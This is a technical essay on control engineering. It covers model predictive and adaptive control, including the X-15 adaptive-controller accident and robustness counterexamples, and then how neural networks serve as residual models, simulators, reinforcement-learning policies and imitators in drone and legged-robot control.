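*Model predictive control* (MPC) includes the limits of the actuators and the plant in its calculation. At every update, the controller uses a model, linear or nonlinear, to predict the plant's motion over the next few seconds from its measured state. It searches for the sequence of commands that best meets the control objective while keeping the prediction within all the limits. It applies only the first command, then repeats the calculation with new measurements at the next update.

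A plan can stay within every limit and still end in a state from which a violation is unavoidable. A car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. A controller that looks only one second ahead predicts no collision until the obstacle is 20 metres away, which is too late. Engineers prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a state from which a simple backup law can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. If such a plan exists now, one also exists at the next update, because the controller can follow the rest of the old plan and then apply the backup law. With a suitable cost function, this requirement also lets theorists prove that the loop is stable.

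The proof holds for the model. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 6 m/s². A controller designed for 8 m/s² may not brake until the obstacle is 25 metres away, and the car then hits it at 10 m/s. Frequent replanning does not help, because the car is already braking as hard as it can. *Robust* MPC plans for the weakest braking the engineer considers possible, so the car starts to brake 33 metres away, even on a dry road. The search must also finish before the next update. This is routine for linear models with simple limits, but with a non-linear model the search can take too long or produce a poor plan.

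### Self-tuning and the X-15

All these methods need some knowledge of the plant before the machine runs. Adaptive control is designed to acquire that knowledge during operation. Interest in it grew in the 1950s, when autopilots had to work over ranges of speed and altitude too wide for fixed gains, as Hovakimyan recounts.

The X-15, a rocket plane that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968, flew as fast as Mach 6.7 and as high as 107 km, where its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which adjusted its gain without an aerodynamic model or a measurement of airspeed. It kept the gain just high enough that the loop moving the control surfaces oscillated slightly, at the verge of instability. A filter picked out oscillations near that loop's natural frequency, and a circuit lowered the gain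 when they exceeded a preset size and raised it when they were smaller. The gain was therefore high in thin air, where the surfaces had little effect, and low in dense air.

The adaptive flight control system in one of the three X-15 aircraft worked well for most of its 65 flights. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports that engineers did not need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics to design it. On a simulator, they changed the aircraft's stability until pilots could not fly it unaided, and the adaptive controller still made the aircraft acceptable to fly. Above the atmosphere and during re-entry, pilots found the adaptive controller clearly better than the fixed-gain controllers in the other two aircraft. In denser air they gave both kinds similar ratings, which suggests that fixed gains were adequate for much of the flight.

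The method assumed that oscillation in the filter's band meant the gain was too high, and that without oscillation the gain could be raised. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe how both assumptions could fail. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain the same frequencies, so they lowered the gain unnecessarily. Large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and hide the oscillation, and the gain then rose until the loop was unstable.

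Both failures occurred on 15 November 1967. According to NASA (2015), a high-voltage component in the motor of an experiment on the wing arced at high altitude and disturbed the aircraft's electronics. In Thompson and Welsh's account, the electrical noise then lowered the gains. The controller switched on its small steering rockets only when the average gain was high, so they were off for most of the flight above the atmosphere. No instrument showed this to the pilot, Michael Adams. He used the manual rockets instead, apparently misread a display, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways. At about 73 km it went into a spin.

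During the spin, the large commands and rotation rates hid the oscillation, and the gains rose to their maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 37 km and fell into thickening air, where the gains should have dropped but stayed high. The horizontal tail surfaces began to swing back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams no longer had effective control of either. The aircraft broke up at about 18 km, and he died.

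*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) gives weight to the electrical and instrument failures as well as the adaptive controller, and to how these failures affected the pilot's decisions. Thompson and Welsh point out that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final loss of control, but they still hold the adaptive design partly responsible because it was supposed to work despite such practical compromises. The MH-96 worked as its designers intended, but they had not considered this combination of conditions.

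*Describing-function analysis* can predict the final oscillation by hand. It replaces a non-linear part, such as a speed-limited actuator, with its average gain at each size of oscillation. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's later review, warned that designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed this case.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident with a reconstructed MH-96 and then with a modern adaptive controller built on top of a gain-scheduled one. With the modern controller, the simulated aircraft recovered and completed the flight. They conclude that such a controller would have brought every X-15 flight to a safe end, but their simulation does not support so broad a claim. It represents the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, whereas in Thompson and Welsh's account the fault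 acted mainly through the gains. They also describe the actuators as limiting how far the surfaces can move but not how fast, although the limit on speed sustained the fatal oscillation.

### Adaptive laws with proofs

The MH-96 had no stability proof. Adaptive laws that did have one followed, and Lavretsky, Annaswamy and Gibson date the milestone for linear plants to 1980. In *model reference adaptive control*, the engineer specifies how the plant should respond, and the controller adjusts its gains to make the plant match. Suppose the plant is dy/dt = −y + 2u, but the engineer does not know the numbers 1 and 2. The desired response to a target r is

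dy_m/dt = −3y_m + 3r

The command u = k_r r − k_y y produces this response exactly if k_y = 1 and k_r = 1.5. The controller starts from other values and changes them according to the error e = y − y_m:

dk_y/dt = e y,  dk_r/dt = −e r

A Lyapunov function shows that this works:

V = ½e² + (k_y − 1)² + (k_r − 1.5)²

Differentiating V along the motion gives dV/dt = −3e², because every term that contains an unknown gain cancels. V therefore never rises, so the error and the gains stay bounded, and the error tends to zero for any bounded target. The adaptive law uses neither of the plant's parameters. It requires only that the plant is first-order and that raising u raises y.

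In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) took this plant and adaptive law and added a fast lag between the command and the output, such as an actuator might cause. The lag delays slow signals by about 0.13 seconds. With fixed gains, the lag would be harmless, because the loop stays stable for every k_y from −0.5 to 17 and the ideal value is 1.

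They then set the target to zero and added a constant disturbance of 3 units to the measured output. With a target of zero, the measured output is also the error, so the adaptive law becomes dk_y/dt = y². A square is never negative, so k_y rises as long as any error remains. A larger gain reduces the error but never removes it, because the controller has no integral term. A rough calculation gives about 13 minutes for k_y to reach 17. In the simulation, the output appeared settled for a long time before the loop went unstable.

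An oscillating disturbance of 0.5 units at 8 radians per second, with a constant target, caused the same slow drift. At 16.1 radians per second the loop failed differently, because the controlled plant's response lags by half a cycle and each correction adds to the error it should remove. An oscillating target at this frequency destabilised the loop even without a disturbance. According to Rohrs and colleagues, making a persistent disturbance smaller only postpones the failure. They found similar behaviour in all the main adaptive laws of the time and concluded that engineers could not use them with confidence.

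When Rohrs and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal, an editor's note said it had already provoked years of discussion. The stability proofs were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the plant's *relative degree*, roughly the number of integrations between the command and the output, and the extra lag raised that number from one to three. The proofs also left out persistent disturbances. A proof covers only plants that meet its assumptions, and every physical plant has some fast dynamics that its model omits. Likewise, in Doyle's optimal-control example, the guarantee does not cover a plant that differs from the model by even 1%.

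### Repairs and L1 control

Control theorists have since developed several fixes. A controller can stop adapting when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance, pull its gains slowly back towards their design values, or cap them. A cap of 5 on k_y would have stopped the drift well before 17. But to choose a safe cap, the engineer needs some idea of the limit, which depends on the dynamics missing from the model. Lavretsky and colleagues date proofs of robustness to bounded disturbances to 1986 and describe several later attempts to cover unmodelled dynamics as well. Hussain, in *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, finds that adaptation can reduce errors and improve margins when the effect of those dynamics is small.

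*L1 adaptive control*, which Hovakimyan helped to develop, separates the speed of learning from the speed of the commands. A predictor calculates the plant's motion from a simple model plus an estimate of the force that model omits. The controller compares the prediction with the measured motion and corrects the estimate very quickly. It then filters out the estimate's fast variations and subtracts the result from the command. The filter prevents rapid adaptation from producing rapid actuator commands, which could excite unmodelled dynamics.

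The designer chooses the filter to satisfy a version of the small-gain condition, which requires a known limit on how steeply the missing force can change with the state. If that limit holds, the theory bounds the deviation from the intended response and guarantees a delay margin that does not vanish as adaptation speeds up. The controller does not correct forces that vary faster than the filter allows. With very fast adaptation, the simplest L1 controllers behave almost like a fixed linear controller that estimates and subtracts a disturbance, so much of their robustness comes from the filter. In flight tests on a small uncrewed aircraft, an L1 controller stayed stable with deliberately added dynamics of the kind Rohrs and colleagues had used.

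NASA kept a fixed-gain controller for its Space Launch System rocket and added an adaptive part to adjust it. The adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and weakens it at frequencies where oscillation is unwanted. The adaptive design is directly linked to classical stability margins. In 2013 NASA tested it on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 rocket-like trajectories.

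### What remains for a learned model to do

A single linear controller loses performance away from its operating point, but this is much less true of classical control as a whole. Scheduling and inversion extend good control across a wide operating range. MPC handles actuator limits that a linear law ignores, robust control tolerates model errors of a known size, and INDI and adaptive control correct for unmodelled forces.

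The engineer must still know limits on the plant's equations in advance, though not the exact equations: the largest model error, the sign and rough size of the command's effect, the weakest braking, and the fastest change in conditions. For a new or damaged machine, these limits can be as hard to establish as the equations. If the limits are too optimistic, the proof no longer applies, but setting them too cautiously makes the machine slow.

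INDI and adaptive control need the least modelling, but they correct for a force missing from the model only after it has changed the motion. This is good enough when the actuators are fast and strong, but a car that must start braking early, or a drone that must tilt before it can resist a gust, needs a prediction. MPC can use one, but its plans are only as good as its model. Engineers can often collect many measurements of the forces that are hardest to describe with equations, such as those of a tyre near its grip limit or of air that depends on its recent flow. A model learned from those measurements could supply the prediction.

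## How neural networks represent non-linear behaviour in a control loop

A neural network can supply that prediction because its fitted curve can bend wherever the measurements do. The engineer does not have to decide in advance which terms the force may contain, as they would when fitting a drag formula.

### Weighted sums and bends

A *feedforward network* passes its inputs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds a constant called a *bias*, and applies a simple non-linear function φ to the total. A network with one *hidden layer*, meaning one layer of such units between input and output, computes

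y = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where the matrices W₁ and W₂ hold the weights and b₁ and b₂ the biases. A common choice for φ is the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without φ, any number of layers would reduce to a single linear formula.

Two ReLU units are enough to describe the weak pendulum motor, which can deliver at most 4.9 N·m. Let x be the torque that the control law prescribes. The units compute h₁ = max(0, x + 4.9) and h₂ = max(0, x − 4.9), and the output is y = h₁ − h₂ − 4.9:

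| Prescribed torque x (N·m) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | 0 | −4.9 |
| 3 | 7.9 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 62 | 66.9 | 57.1 | 4.9 |

Each unit adds one bend to the network's output curve, so a network with more units can follow a smooth curve more closely. Three straight pieces match the pendulum's gravity torque to within 0.32 N·m between upright and 90 degrees, while the linearised model is wrong by up to 5.6 N·m over the same range. Six pieces reduce the network's error to about 0.08 N·m.

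In a larger network, training sets the weights. Engineers collect N examples of inputs xᵢ with correct outputs yᵢ and minimise the *loss*, the average squared error of the network F:

L = (1/N) Σ ‖yᵢ − F(xᵢ)‖²

*Gradient descent* repeatedly changes every weight by a small step in the direction that reduces L. *Back-propagation* uses the chain rule to calculate the necessary derivatives in one pass from the output back to the input.

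### The universal approximation theorem

In 1989 mathematicians proved that one hidden layer is enough for any continuous function. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, worked with *sigmoidal* functions s(t), which tend to 0 as t falls and to 1 as t rises. Let s be continuous and sigmoidal, let f be any continuous function on the unit cube (where every input lies between 0 and 1), and let ε be any positive number. Then there is a finite sum

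G(x) = Σ aⱼ s(wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

for which |G(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, extended the result to any closed and bounded set of inputs, and to any s that rises from 0 to 1 without falling, even if it jumps. The two ReLU units of the motor example form such a function once shifted and rescaled, so the theorem also covers ReLU networks.

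The theorem doesn't give the number of units needed. Cybenko stressed that he had proved only that a suitable network exists, and he suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms". The difficulty comes from the number of inputs. Six pieces were enough for a torque that depends on one angle, but a grid with six steps along each of 12 inputs has about 2.2 billion cells. A force that varies smoothly, or depends mainly on a few combinations of its inputs, needs far fewer units, but engineers can't use the theorem to determine whether the plant's force is of this kind.

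The universal approximation theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find suitable weights. Gradient descent can stop at poor ones, and it fits only the available examples. Hornik and colleagues attributed any failure in applications to inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target. Control engineers often face the last problem. The force on a drone, for example, depends partly on the recent airflow, so no function of its present position, speed and command can fit that force exactly. Adding recent measurements to the inputs can help.

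The theorem places no limit on the error outside the chosen set of inputs. This is consistent with what happened when Ashton and colleagues tested their airliner networks at angles of attack beyond those in the training data.

A network can fit a stabilising control law closely and still leave the closed loop unstable at the target, because stability there depends on the slope of the control law as well as its value. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u with the law u = −2x, which gives dx/dt = −x and a steady return to zero. Suppose a network computes −2x + 0.01 sin(200x) instead. Its error never exceeds 0.01, but its slope at x = 0 is 0 instead of −2. After a small disturbance, the state now moves away from zero and settles about 0.0095 to one side. This offset would be harmless in many machines, but in some plants small command errors can grow large over many steps.

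### A residual model inside a classical law

A *residual model* leaves the engineer's equations in place and learns only the force they miss. Drones need such a correction when they land, because the air between the rotors and the floor adds lift. Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Lander*, started from Newton's law:

m dv/dt = mg + f_u + f_a

Here f_u is the thrust that a standard rotor model predicts, and f_a is any other force the air exerts. A pilot flew the 1.47 kg drone by hand for just under six minutes, first at heights between 5 cm and 1.5 m and then in random motions. The team calculated f_a at each moment by subtracting gravity and predicted thrust from the drone's mass times its measured acceleration. They then trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to predict f_a from height, velocity, attitude and motor commands.

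Their controller is a form of feedback linearisation with the network's estimate f̂_a as an additional term. The rotors should produce the force

f_d = m dv_r/dt − Ks − mg − f̂_a

where v_r is a reference velocity that leads back to the planned path, s is the gap between the actual and reference velocities, and K is a matrix of gains. Substituting this into Newton's law leaves

m ds/dt + Ks = f_a − f̂_a

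Feedback therefore has to correct only the error in the network's force prediction. The network also compensates before the drone drifts, which an integral term cannot do.

There is a complication, because the motor commands affect the predicted force and the predicted force affects the commands. The controller deals with this by giving the network the previous commands as inputs. But if the network is too sensitive to them, each correction provokes a larger one at the next update. Shi and colleagues therefore limited the network's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. For a ReLU network this constant is at most the product of the layers' *spectral norms*, where the spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. *Spectral normalisation* rescales each layer's weights during training:

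W̄ = (W / ‖W‖) × γ^(1/(L+1))

With L hidden layers there are L + 1 matrices, so the product of their norms is γ, the limit the designer chose. The bound can be loose. In the motor example, each of the two layers has a norm of √2, so the bound is 2, but the steepest slope is 1. A tight limit can also prevent the network from fitting a force that changes steeply.

In ten landing attempts, the controller with the network landed the drone, while the same control law without the learned term left it about 13 cm off the ground. The network also reduced sideways drift by up to 90%. A linear learned correction reduced the height error but not enough to land the drone, which suggests that the non-linearity mattered. Without spectral normalisation, the network sometimes produced unexpected commands that led to a crash.

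The baseline contained no ground-effect model, so these flights are better evidence for modelling the ground effect than for using a neural network to do it. Shi and colleagues compared the network with a textbook ground-effect formula only on prediction accuracy, and the network was much more accurate. They also tried an integral term and found the results sensitive to its gain.

In a second task, the drone circled over the edge of a table, and the network reduced the height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm. The team collected new data for this task and added the drone's horizontal position to the network's inputs. The network therefore learned where that table stood, and would still predict extra lift at that spot if someone moved the table.

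Researchers still use residual networks, and now pay more attention to the form of the correction. PCARNN-DCBF, the 2025 paper on virtual fences for ground vehicles, builds its residual network so that the commands still enter the model linearly. A controller can then find the best safe command by solving a simple optimisation problem at every update.

### A learned model for prediction or simulation

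A network can also replace all or part of the plant model. The engineer records states and commands and trains the network F̂ to predict the next state:

x_{k+1} = F̂(x_k, u_k)

To predict further ahead, a planner feeds each prediction back into the network as the next input, so errors compound. If the network overstates the growth of a motion by 1% per step, its prediction is 2.7 times too large after 100 steps. Engineers can reduce this problem by using a network only for the part of the plant they understand least. On the drifting car, Broadbent, Weber and colleagues used their front-tyre network inside a model predictive controller and kept physical equations for the rest of the car.

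ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a medium dog, is the best-known case of a learned model used for simulation. Its motors drive the 12 joints through springs, and the torque at a joint depends on delays, friction and internal control software as well as on the command. An existing analytical model of these actuators had nearly a hundred parameters. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, trained a network to predict the torque τ instead:

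τ_t = N(e_t, e_{t−0.01}, e_{t−0.02}, ω_t, ω_{t−0.01}, ω_{t−0.02})

Here e is the gap between the commanded and actual joint angle, ω is the joint's speed, and the subscripts are times in seconds. The past values substitute for internal states that no sensor measures. The network has three hidden layers of 32 units each and about 2,400 adjustable numbers.

Data collection took less than four minutes. The robot moved its feet in waves of 1 to 25 cycles per second while the researchers pushed it by hand, and recordings from all 12 joints gave more than a million samples. The wide range of frequencies was necessary because with a narrower range, the trained model produced unnatural oscillations in simulation.

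On data it had not seen in training, the network's average error was 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for a model of an ideal actuator that delivers any torque instantly. When the robot later walked under learned control, the network's error rose to 0.97 N·m and the ideal model's to 5.74 N·m. The network's error was therefore about 30% higher on the motions it was meant to simulate than on the kind it had learned from, but still only about a sixth of the ideal model's.

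Hwangbo and colleagues combined a neural network model of a robot's actuators with standard equations for its rigid limbs and its contact with the ground. They then trained walking controllers in three simulators that differed only in the actuator model. The controller trained with the neural network model worked on the real robot. With the controllers trained on an ideal model and a hand-tuned analytical model, the robot fell before completing a step, even though the team had spent more than a week tuning the analytical model.

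*Scalable Identification of Physics-Based and Neural Dynamics from Partial Measurements* (2026), on vehicle models, covers the harder case where sensors record only part of the state. ANYmal's actuators had the same problem on a small scale, and a few past measurements were enough to make up for the missing states.

### A policy trained by trial and error

A *policy* is a network that maps measurements directly to commands. For most plants, nobody has a list of correct commands to train it on, so the engineer defines a cost or reward function and trains the network to optimise it.

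If the plant's equations are known and smooth, back-propagation can carry the derivatives of the training objective through the simulated motion and into the network. *Neural Networks Structured for Control Application to Aircraft Landing* (Schley, Chauvin and colleagues, 1990) applied this method to a simulated airliner landing in two phases, a straight descent and a flare that began at about 45 feet. The network contained two PID laws, each with a sigmoidal switch that used altitude to determine how much of the law's output reached the command. Training set the gains and the switches to minimise the sum of squared errors in altitude and sink rate, plus a penalty for poorly damped motion.

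Over 1,000 simulated landings, in winds from a 10 ft/s tailwind to a 40 ft/s headwind, the average touchdown point moved by about 370 feet and the average sink rate stayed between 1.4 and 2.2 ft/s. Schley and colleagues could read an ordinary gain schedule from the trained weights. They reported no comparison with a hand-tuned schedule, so the work shows that training can find a good schedule automatically, but not that it finds a better one.

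If the engineer has no usable equations, a second network trained to predict the plant's behaviour can supply the derivatives, a common arrangement according to IEEE's *Neurocontrollers*. With a walking robot, however, the derivatives change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground. *Reinforcement learning* does without them. At each step t the policy receives an observation, issues a command and collects a reward r_t. Training adjusts the weights to maximise the expected total

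E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ]

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. (It has nothing to do with the γ of spectral normalisation.)

In the common *policy gradient* method, the network outputs an average command μ and the controller adds random variation of standard deviation σ. Suppose the command actually issued was a, and the rewards that followed exceeded expectations by an amount A. The training algorithm then shifts μ in proportion to

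A (a − μ) / σ²

Training raises the average torque for a situation if a slightly larger torque than average led to a better result, and lowers it if the result was worse. The calculation needs no derivative of the plant, but the random variation makes each trial unreliable evidence, so training takes a very large number of trials. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, remarked that a learning controller for a helicopter might crash thousands of aircraft before it found a stable control law.

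Hwangbo and colleagues trained ANYmal's controller in simulation for this reason. The simulator computed nearly 500,000 time steps per second, and training on about 250 million steps took roughly four hours on one desktop computer. They also varied the simulated robot's masses and dimensions to allow for errors in the rest of the model. The finished policy takes 25 microseconds to compute a target angle for each joint from the robot's recent states.

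On the real robot, the policy followed random speed commands with an average error of 0.143 m/s, compared with 0.231 m/s for the best existing ANYmal controller. The paper describes the older controller's error as about 95% higher, but by these averages it was 62% higher. With another policy, the robot ran at 1.5 m/s, beating its previous record of 1.2 m/s, and its motors reached their maximum torque and speed. The older controllers planned the motion in separate stages that did not take these limits into account.

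Training optimises a policy for the reward the engineer wrote, so leaving a hazard out of that reward can be dangerous. A third ANYmal policy got the robot back on its feet after a fall from all nine starting positions the team tried. Teaching the robot to stand up was no harder than the other tasks, but the policy still took about a week to develop, mainly because the team found it difficult to express safety concerns such as hard impacts and collisions with fragile parts in the reward.

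Each of these policies could do only one kind of task. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a later system on the same robot family, in which one learned module chooses among several learned skills from moment to moment. The robot could climb a 0.9-metre-high platform, again using the motors' full torque.

### A network that imitates a slower controller

Sometimes a good controller exists but takes too long to compute its commands. Model predictive control with a detailed non-linear model is a typical case. An engineer can run it offline, record the commands u*ᵢ that it chooses in many states xᵢ, and train a network π to reproduce them by minimising

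Σ ‖u*ᵢ − π(xᵢ)‖²

Training a network to copy a slow controller is called *imitation learning*, and the slow controller is the *expert*. This training is much simpler than reinforcement learning because every example comes with the right answer. But the examples come only from states that the expert visits, and the network's mistakes lead it to other states.

Suppose a vehicle's deviation x from its path grows by 10% per step when nobody steers, so x_{k+1} = 1.1x_k + u_k. The expert applies u = −0.6x, which halves the deviation each step. In the expert's recordings, the vehicle is almost always on the path, with x and u both close to zero. A network that outputs a constant 1 mm therefore matches the recordings to within about 1 mm, but it never steers back. The vehicle is 1.2 metres off the path after 50 steps and 138 metres off after 100. If the network had learned the expert's slope of −0.6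 and still made a constant error of 1 mm, the vehicle would have stayed within 2 mm of the path.

A plant that returns to its path without steering can have the same problem. If the deviation x shrinks by 10% per step when nobody steers, a network that steers slightly the wrong way, with u = 0.2x, makes it grow by 10% per step. Recordings in which x is always close to zero can't rule out such a network.

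*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that if the plant may be unstable, any method that learns only from recordings of an expert can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps. Even when the plant and the expert are both smooth and stable, there are some tasks on which a broad class of smooth imitators makes errors in operation that are exponentially larger than the best achievable error on the recordings. When a network chooses from a fixed list of symbols, as in text generation, errors grow at most polynomially. These worst-case results don't predict that a particular imitator will fail, but they do mean that a small error on recorded data is weak evidence that a controller will perform well in the closed loop.

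The theorems apply to learning without further help from the expert. When the expert is a program, engineers can easily provide that help by running the network in simulation, recording the states it reaches, having the slow controller compute the right command for each, and retraining the network. In the vehicle example, a single state with x = 1 cm and the command −6 mm would reveal the missing slope.

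A network can imitate the expert well and still lose the expert's safety margin. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s had to start braking 25 metres from an obstacle. If a network copies that decision but brakes 0.1 seconds late, the car has only 23 metres left and hits the obstacle at 5.7 m/s. Model predictive control checks each plan against the limits before acting, but the network only reproduces the commands that usually resulted from that check.

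### Authority and what remains of classical analysis

A network's position in the loop determines how much damage a wrong output can do and how much of the usual theory an engineer can keep:

| Use of the network | Its authority over the commands | Classical analysis that still applies |
|---|---|---|
| Residual model | Adds a correction to a classical law | Most of it, if the engineer can bound the prediction error |
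| Learned model in a planner | Indirect, but it shapes every plan | Proofs about the planner, for plants close enough to the learned model |
| Learned model in a simulator | None while the machine runs | Depends on the controller designed with it |
| Policy from reinforcement learning | Sets the commands | Little, unless the engineer analyses the network itself |
| Imitation of a slower controller | Sets the commands | The expert's proofs, only if the imitation error stays small in every state the plant reaches |

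With a residual model, the engineer can also cap the network's output. The drone in the landing experiments weighs about 14 N. If the controller caps the output at 3 N, even a badly wrong prediction disturbs the drone by no more than 3 N beyond the real aerodynamic force, and robust control can allow for a disturbance of known maximum size. The cap also means that the network can cancel no more than 3 N of the aerodynamic force.

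A policy has no comparable limit, because one low enough to make the policy harmless would also prevent it from controlling the machine. The policy can still leave part of the work to classical control. For example, ANYmal's policy sets joint angles, and the actuators' own feedback loops turn these into torques.

Kretchmar applied some classical analysis to a network that issues commands while it continues to learn. He treated the network's non-linear functions and changing weights as a bounded uncertainty, as robust control treats model errors, and adjusted the weights only within ranges for which the stability tests held. Like other robust designs, this one can be overcautious, because its guarantee must also cover networks that training would never produce.

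## How learned controllers deal with unknown conditions

The landing drone's network learned the air forces above one floor and one table. A drone in service must also fly in wind, with new payloads and with damaged propellers, and nobody can record training data for every combination. A network that supplies what the model omits must therefore also cope with conditions missing from its training data.

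### Robustness, adaptation and extrapolation

Handling unknown conditions can mean three things. A controller is *robust* if one fixed rule works acceptably over a range of conditions. It is *adaptive* if it changes its behaviour during operation to suit the conditions it meets. It *extrapolates* if it still works outside the range engineers designed or trained it for.

Suppose a vehicle's position error x changes at each step by b times the command u:

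x_{k+1} = x_k + b u_k

The factor b lies between 0.5 and 2, depending on the load. A robust controller can use the fixed law u = −0.8x, which multiplies the error by 1 − 0.8b at each step. In the worst cases, 60% of the error remains after a step, and no other fixed gain has a better worst case. An adaptive controller can apply the same command once, calculate b from how far the vehicle moved, and remove the remaining error at the second step, provided the measurements are accurate.

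Now let b be 3. The fixed law multiplies the error by −1.4 at every step, so the vehicle swings further out each time. The adaptive calculation still works because its equation holds with the new value of b. But a network that learned to estimate b from examples up to 2 might output 2 for every larger value, and the loop would then settle for any b below 4 and diverge above it. Adaptation therefore helps with extrapolation only while the controller's assumptions about the plant hold, and those assumptions are hard to identify in a network.

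### Domain randomisation

Engineers usually make a policy robust by *domain randomisation*, which means training it in many simulated versions of the plant. At the start of each trial the simulator draws a new set of physical parameters ξ, such as masses and motor delays, from ranges that the engineer has chosen. Training then maximises the expected reward over all of them:

E_ξ [ E[ Σ γᵗ r_t ] ]

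Robust control protects against the worst plant in the set, whereas training maximises an average, so the trained controller can behave poorly on a few plants if it behaves better on the rest. In the vehicle example, the gain that minimises the average squared error after one step, with every b in the range equally likely, is 0.71. It leaves 64% of the error when b is 0.5, slightly more than the robust law does. The difference is small here, but a rare and dangerous condition has little weight in an average unless the engineer samples it more often or penalises failure heavily.

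A fixed policy that has to control many different plants also tends to be cautious. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, give the example of a quadrotor in a state that is critical for models with weak motors. A policy that cannot identify which quadrotor it is flying has to choose the command that saves the weak one, even if the actual drone has more thrust available. How much this caution reduces performance depends on the task. Eschmann and colleagues credit a racing policy by Ferede and colleagues (2025) with impressive agility, although it has no memory and flies two drones whose maximum thrust is about 5.8 and 11 times their weight.

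### Inferring the conditions from recent flight

A policy can avoid much of this caution if it receives recent measurements and commands as well as the present ones. If a motor command of 1 produces an acceleration of 1, and a command of 2 produces an acceleration of 4, thrust must grow faster than in proportion to the command. A *recurrent network* keeps such information in a *hidden state*, a list of numbers h that it updates at every step:

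h_t = g(h_{t−1}, o_t),  u_t = π(h_t)

Here o_t contains the latest measurements and the previous command. The weights in g and π stay constant in flight, but the policy is still adaptive because h differs between drones, so the same measurement can lead to different commands.

RAPTOR is a policy of this kind for quadrotors, with a hidden state of 16 numbers and only 2,084 adjustable weights. Eschmann and colleagues first tried to train one recurrent policy by reinforcement learning on many simulated drones and saw no sign of progress. They then split the training into two stages. In the first, which took about 34 hours on a laptop, they sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors and trained a separate *teacher* policy for each. The teachers could observe everything in the simulation, including the motor speeds and the random outside force. In the second stage, which took another 1.9 hours, a single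 *student* learned to reproduce the commands of all 1,000 teachers without being told which drone it was flying.

After a short warm-up, the student flew the simulated drones while the teachers supplied the correct command for each state it reached. This avoids the weakness of imitation from fixed recordings. To imitate a teacher tailored to the drone, the student has to infer the drone's relevant properties from its motion. Eschmann and colleagues confirmed that it does by fitting a linear formula that predicts a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from the student's 16 hidden numbers. The formula reached an R² of 0.949 on held-out data.

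The same network then flew ten real quadrotors without retraining, although they weighed between 32 g and 2.4 kg and had different motors, propellers and flight software. On the Crazyflie, a small commercial drone, its root-mean-square error around a fast figure-eight was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy that the same group had trained only for the Crazyflie. The gap was wider for horizontal error alone, at 0.19 m against 0.15 m. These comparisons are with other neural policies, so they show that one network can replace many, but not that it flies better than a well-tuned classical controller on each drone.

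Eschmann and colleagues also tested conditions outside the training set. The policy had trained only on simulated drones with rigid frames and four identical propellers, but it flew a drone with a flexible frame and another with a mix of two-bladed and three-bladed propellers. It also recovered after someone struck a hovering drone from below and tipped it past 90 degrees. In a separate simulator, the team tested a drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of 12, compared with a maximum of 5 in training. The drone remained stable and could follow fast paths, but with a substantial height error. Tracking became excellent when the team limited the drone's thrust to a ratio of 5. In this test the policy lost accuracy before it lost stability, which is preferable to the reverse, but a result from one drone model does not show that this will always happen.

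### What the simulator leaves out

The *simulator gap* is the difference between the plant a policy trained on and the one it controls, including the sensors and computers around it. Eschmann and colleagues found that delays in the flight software mattered more than errors in the drones' physical parameters, which were fairly easy to measure. Some of the real drones bobbed slowly up and down. These drones received velocity measurements directly from a motion-capture system by radio, and the team reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying those measurements by 10 to 30 milliseconds, or one to three control steps.

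They hypothesise that the policy judges the effect of its commands mainly from changes in velocity, so a late measurement makes the drone seem to respond differently from how it actually does. If so, the ability to infer conditions made the policy newly sensitive to delays, because it had learned to interpret every pattern in its measurements as a property of the drone. They propose randomising delays during training as well. That should work, but engineers could only add random delays to the simulator once they knew that delays mattered.

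An engineer who trains a controller in simulation therefore no longer needs the drone's exact mass or thrust curve, but someone still has to write equations that contain the important effects and choose parameter ranges wide enough to include the real drone. The parameters must also fit together, because randomly combining masses, sizes and motors would mostly produce drones that nobody could build. RAPTOR derives each simulated drone's properties from a few independent quantities using physical relationships, so that the properties vary together as they do in real drones.

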